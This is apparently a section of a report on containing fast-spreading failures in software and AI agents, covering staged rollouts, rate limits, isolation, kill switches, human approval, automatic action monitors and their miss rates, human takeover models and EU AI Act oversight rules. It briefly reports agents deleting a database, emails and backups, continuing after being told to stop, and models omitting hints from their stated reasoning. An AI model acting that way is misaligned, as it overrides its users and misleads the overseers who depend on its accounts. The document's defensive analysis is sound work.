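Cloudflare's engineers needed about 126 minutes from detection to diagnosis in November 2025. With a diagnostic tool that is right 35 percent of the time and takes ten minutes to check, the expected time falls to 92 minutes if engineers discard wrong suggestions right after the check. If each wrong suggestion wastes another hour, the expected time rises to 131 minutes, longer than without the tool. At 56 percent accuracy, the tool would save about 34 minutes even with the wasted hour. Faster diagnosis would not help with a deletion that takes nine seconds, but in an outage as long as Cloudflare's, the tool's value depends more on how quickly people can rule out a wrong answer than on how quickly the model produces one.

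### Explaining what an agent did

The benchmarks mostly cover ordinary software faults, such as a full disk or a blocked connection. When an AI agent causes the harm, every component may be working as designed. Engineers can see from the log that the agent deleted a database, and that may be all they need to know to restore it from a backup. To understand why the agent deleted it, they would also need to know how the model interpreted its instructions.

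Asking the agent for its reasons is unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models test questions with hints about the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time on average. DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Later models may do better, but the fluency of an explanation isn't evidence that it is true. A second AI system could examine the first agent's logs, but then, as Woods notes about cockpits, people are monitoring automation that monitors other automation, and they need to see what both are doing.

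Understanding an agent's actions matters less for stopping it than for deciding whether to run it again. OpenAI was sensible to take the overloaded service offline on 5 July without fully understanding what its agents were doing. But it also restarted the evaluations without that understanding, and the activity soon returned.

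## Ways to slow the spread or stop sooner

Software has no equivalent of grid frequency to trigger a halt, but engineers can slow a fault down, limit how far it spreads, or let people stop it sooner.

| Measure | What triggers it | What it changes | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | every release | lengthens spread time | good changes arrive later | the fault stays hidden until after the last stage |
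| Rate limit | activity above a cap | lengthens doubling time | slows legitimate bursts | one action does all the harm |
| Isolation | nothing, since it is always on | limits the extent | duplicate equipment | the partitions share a component |
| Stop control | a person's decision | shortens the action stage | half-finished work | nobody can reach it, or it has a fault of its own |
| Approval | an action on a list | holds the action until someone answers | waiting | people approve out of habit |
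| Delayed settlement | every transaction or deletion | lengthens the intervention window | correct transactions wait too | nobody notices before the delay ends |
| Automatic monitor | an action that looks dangerous | cuts detection and action to seconds | false alarms | it misses some dangerous actions |
| Human takeover | a run of recent errors | makes further errors less likely | staff time | people learn of the errors too late |

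### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a firm sends a change to a few machines, waits to see whether they keep working, and then sends it to a larger group. CrowdStrike did not do this with the data file that crashed Windows machines in July 2024. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a new procedure for sending such files to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each. Customers can also choose when and where to accept these files.

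Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to eight million machines in four stages (0.1, 1, 10 and 100 percent) and had still taken 78 minutes to withdraw it.

| Wait between stages | Machines that receive the faulty file | Time for a good file to reach everyone |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8,000,000 | at once |
| 20 minutes | 8,000,000 | 1 hour |
| 30 minutes | 800,000 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 80,000 | 3 hours |
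| 90 minutes | 8,000 | 4 hours 30 minutes |

The wait between stages has to be longer than the response time to keep the fault in the first stage. With 20-minute waits, the rollout would have finished before anyone stopped it. But if an automatic health check had stopped it after five minutes, the same waits would have kept the fault to 8,000 machines. A firm that detects trouble quickly can therefore release quickly. One Cloudflare system now has more than 50 staged releases in a week.

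Security firms have a good reason to dislike waiting, because a file that describes a new attack is most useful in its first hours. With three 90-minute waits, nine in ten customers would go without it for four and a half hours. Cloudflare makes a new version of its bot-detection file every five minutes, so even with three ten-minute waits, six newer versions would exist before the first reached everyone. The December 2025 outage also began with work on an urgent security fix.

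Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company already released software in stages, but its configuration changes reached 90 percent of its servers within seconds. Cloudflare concluded that near-instant deployment is often useful but rarely necessary. By May 2026 it had built a system that releases most internal configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if errors rise. In at least one service, free customers get each change first, so they bear most of the risk.

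A staged rollout limits the damage from a fault only if the fault appears during the rollout. Google released new code region by region from 29 May 2025, according to the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived. The first such change came on 12 June. Google did not stage it, so it reached every region within seconds and the code crashed everywhere.

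### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how much a system may do in a given time. For example, after its October 2025 outage, AWS announced a velocity control that limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when its health checks fail.

The time such a limit gains depends on what it caps. Suppose a fault removes one server, and the total removed then doubles every two minutes. The total reaches 1,000 after about 20 minutes. If a rule halves the rate at which each removal leads to others, the total doubles every four minutes and reaches 1,000 after about 40.

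Capping the rate of removals across the whole system gains more time. A limit of ten a minute has no effect for nearly ten minutes, until about 29 servers are gone. After that, growth is linear, so each doubling takes longer. Going from 100 to 200 takes ten minutes, and from 400 to 800 takes 40. The thousandth server is removed after about 107 minutes, which is enough time for many of the responses in the cloud outages.

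AWS's control applies to each load balancer separately, so total removals can still grow if more balancers are affected. It could also do harm if a third of the servers really had failed, because the balancer might keep sending customers to them.

AWS also plans to slow incoming work in some systems as their queues grow, to prevent another congestive collapse. The limits that engineers imposed by hand during the outage helped the systems recover, but customers who tried to start new servers got "request limit exceeded" errors. AWS did not remove the last limits until 1:50 p.m., more than three hours after launches had returned to normal.

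Operators can cap the number of deletions or payments an AI agent makes per minute. A cap on deletions would have limited the loss in the Meta director's inbox, where the agent deleted emails one after another, but it would not stop a single command from deleting a whole database.

### Isolation between partitions

A firm can also divide its system into partitions that don't depend on one another, so that a fault in one stops at its boundary. The fault still spreads just as fast within its partition, but with ten equal partitions it can harm only a tenth of the customers, however late people respond. The firm has to buy duplicate equipment and spare capacity that the partitions can't share.

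Shared components undermine the isolation between regions. Google's regions ran separate copies of the same code, but its policy data was global because customers' quotas were global. In the AWS outage, a defect made the Redshift data service look up user groups in northern Virginia, so Redshift customers in every region could not run queries with one type of login for about an hour and a half.

If a share s of faults travels through something that all m partitions use, the average fault affects

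s + (1 − s) / m

of the customers. With ten partitions and s at 20 percent, that is 28 percent. Increasing the number of partitions to 100 only brings it down to about 21 percent, while halving s with the original ten brings it down to 19 percent. Finding shared components is therefore likely to be a better use of money than adding partitions, although the Redshift defect shows how easily a firm can overlook one.

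Engineers can also isolate one product from another. Cloudflare's software now keeps the last good version of a file if it can't read the new one. If it has no usable version, in some cases it lets traffic through unchecked, which may admit some bots but keeps the website online.

### Stop controls

Google had included a "red button" in its new code to turn off the affected part if something went wrong, according to the copy of its report that Ventrata posted. Its engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had deployed the red button within 40 minutes, Cyber Security News reports. Even with a stop built in advance, the engineers may have needed half an hour to deploy it after they knew the cause.

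A stop control can also cause a failure. Prince's list of repairs after Cloudflare's November outage included more global kill switches, and 17 days later an existing kill switch set off the December outage. According to Cloudflare (2025), staff followed the standard procedure for turning off a rule, but nobody had ever used the switch on that type of rule, and an old bug made the software crash. A kill switch has to work everywhere at once, so engineers can't roll it out slowly when it's needed and have to test it beforehand on everything it might turn off.

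People also need access to the tools that stop a failure. In both of its outages, Cloudflare's security systems kept staff from reaching the tools they needed. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools. The company has since created backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practiced using it in April 2026.

The authority to stop a system matters as much as access to it. At the rate Knight Capital was losing money, five minutes spent looking for an executive to approve a shutdown would have cost about $50 million. A firm can avoid that delay by deciding in advance who may stop which systems, and by promising not to punish engineers for stops that turn out to be unnecessary. Keeping that promise is the harder part, because the losses from an unnecessary stop are easier to see than the losses a stop prevented.

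Reid and colleagues distinguish an AI agent's model, which plans, from its "harness", the software that turns the model's output into actions. A message telling the agent to stop is only more input to the model, so the agent may continue, as the Meta director found. A stop in the harness prevents the next action whatever the model produces.

Neither kind of stop cancels an action already under way. A database will normally finish a deletion it has begun, and a sent email can't be recalled. Agents that the first one started may also keep running. A fuller stop would cancel queued jobs and withdraw the agent's passwords and access keys, so that anything still running can do no more. A fuller stop is more likely to leave work half done, so a firm may want both a pause and a full stop.

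### Approval and delay before irreversible actions

If a person has to approve each risky action, a failure can spread only as fast as that person approves the actions. Whether this helps depends on how carefully people check them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97 percent of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed, though many of those rejections may have been a matter of taste.

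The same post describes an experiment that provides stronger evidence. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

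Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with that automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Careful engineers would surely do better on systems they are responsible for, and Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes. But even the testers who had seen few requests missed five out of six dangerous commands, so asking less often would solve only part of the problem.

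People also switch the requests off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them altogether.

A delay works even if nobody is paying attention at the right moment. Software can hide deleted data for a set period before erasing it, and a supplier can hold an order before acting on it. The delay has to be longer than the response time in most incidents. The invented firm described earlier contains 90 of its 100 incidents in five minutes, nine in an hour and one in 24 hours. A two-hour delay would be enough for 99 of them, but covering the last would take more than a day. The extra storage usually costs little, although the law may require some data, such as a customer's medical file, to be erased promptly. The hidden copy must also be kept where the agent can't delete it, unlike PocketOS's backups, which its agent also deleted.

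### Automatic monitors and false alarms

An automatic monitor examines each action before an agent carries it out and blocks those that look dangerous. It can do this in seconds, without a person. Because dangerous actions are rare, even an accurate monitor may raise mostly false alarms.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the figures needed to estimate how many. Its monitor blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. If b is the share of actions that are dangerous, f the false alarm rate and d the share of dangerous actions the monitor catches, the share of needless stops is

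f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + d × b).

Anthropic doesn't say how common dangerous actions are, so the table tries three values.

| Dangerous actions | Caught, per 100,000 actions | Safe actions blocked | Share of stops that are needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 98% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent, but that hardly changes the last column. The false alarm rate matters much more. Anthropic's monitor uses a quick filter, followed by a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The quick filter alone would block 8.5 percent of ordinary actions, about 21 times as many as the two steps together, though it would miss fewer of the dangerous ones.

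False alarms are tolerable if each one disrupts little work. If every alarm ended the session, an agent taking 200 actions would have a 55 percent chance of losing its work to a false one. Anthropic's monitor instead blocks only the flagged action and lets the agent try another way. It calls a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and ends the session if no person is available. Three false alarms in a row would be very rare if they were independent, but they may not be, because an agent may need the same harmless action each time.

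In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, may or may not cover deleting its history.

### When a person should take back control

A firm that lets an agent work alone also has to decide when someone should take over and when to hand the work back. Yan and colleagues modeled this decision mathematically. At any time in their model, either a person directs the project with help from AI, which is reliable but expensive, or a fixed AI system runs it alone, which is cheap but riskier. Each error makes further errors more likely for a while. When a person is in charge, they also choose how much effort to put into checking, and Yan and colleagues assume that checking weakens this effect.

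The best policy for switching work between a person and the machine balances progress and final quality against staffing, checking, instability and the number of handovers. After a cluster of errors, it can be worth keeping a person in charge even once the work looks fine again, because the risk of more errors is still high. A period without errors makes it safer to hand the work back to the machine.

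In simulations, a policy that learned when to switch control between the AI and a person scored somewhat better than leaving either in charge throughout. In runs that began with the AI in charge, raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value cut the share of time under human control from 76.0 to 13.7 percent. People spent more time in control when errors more strongly triggered further errors. These results come from an invented project, so the direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

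The policy also doesn't choose the moment of a takeover. It sets a rate ν, and the chance that the switch has happened within a time h is

1 − e^(−νh).

At an average of one switch every five minutes, there is still a 14 percent chance that nobody has taken over after ten minutes. Yan and colleagues say that this isn't an emergency stop and that critical incidents may need one.

For fast failures, the model's most important omission is the delay in detecting errors, since it assumes that the supervisor learns of them promptly. Suppose instead the extra risk from an error halves every ten minutes, and the supervisor finds out after 30. By then, seven-eighths of that risk has passed, any further errors it caused have already happened, and taking over achieves little. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delays let errors accumulate and may make steady supervision more valuable than reacting.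 In the agent breaches of 2026, where developers took days or months to notice, a policy that waited for a known error would have left the agents unsupervised throughout. The model also assumes that people work at full skill from the moment they take over, which real drivers and operators can't do.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state", as quoted in SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Implementation Guide*. Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

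These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. Before the final vote, SAIG gave 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and vehicles. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the final text moved the deadlines to 2027 and 2028. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing the technical standards, according to the official text on EUR-Lex.

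Article 14 does not specify how quickly a stop must work. It also leaves open what counts as effective oversight, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes as an unsolved problem. A provider could install a working stop button and still have overseers who notice trouble an hour late. Many of the agents that could pass mistakes between firms, such as those that order lamps or write code, would probably not count as high-risk.

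### Whether competition punishes the slow

A firm that adds delays may lose business to one that doesn't, and there is some evidence for this. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted its automatic check submit about 25 percent more code changes than others. However, the firms that adopted it may have differed in other ways, and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful software. In the Magentic Marketplace experiment, buyers' agents strongly favoured whichever seller answered first.

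A firm has the least reason to adopt a delay when the benefit goes to other firms. Suppose a delay costs a firm $2,000 a day and prevents a failure that would otherwise happen about once in 1,000 days. If that failure would cost the firm $1 million and its trading partners $4 million, the delay saves the firm $1,000 a day on average and its partners $4,000. The combined savings exceed the cost, but the firm loses $1,000 a day if it adopts the delay alone. A rule that applies to every firm solves this. Stock exchanges, for example, all halt together so that none can take the others' business.

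The objection is weaker against measures that don't slow a firm down until something goes wrong, such as a stop button or a cap set well above normal activity. Isolation costs money but doesn't make customers wait.

Firms also lose business when they fail. Cloudflare and CrowdStrike both slowed their rollouts after outages that angered their customers, without a regulator ordering it, so competition apparently didn't stop either firm from becoming more careful. But they slowed down only after the damage, and Cloudflare had a second outage before it had finished the changes prompted by the first.
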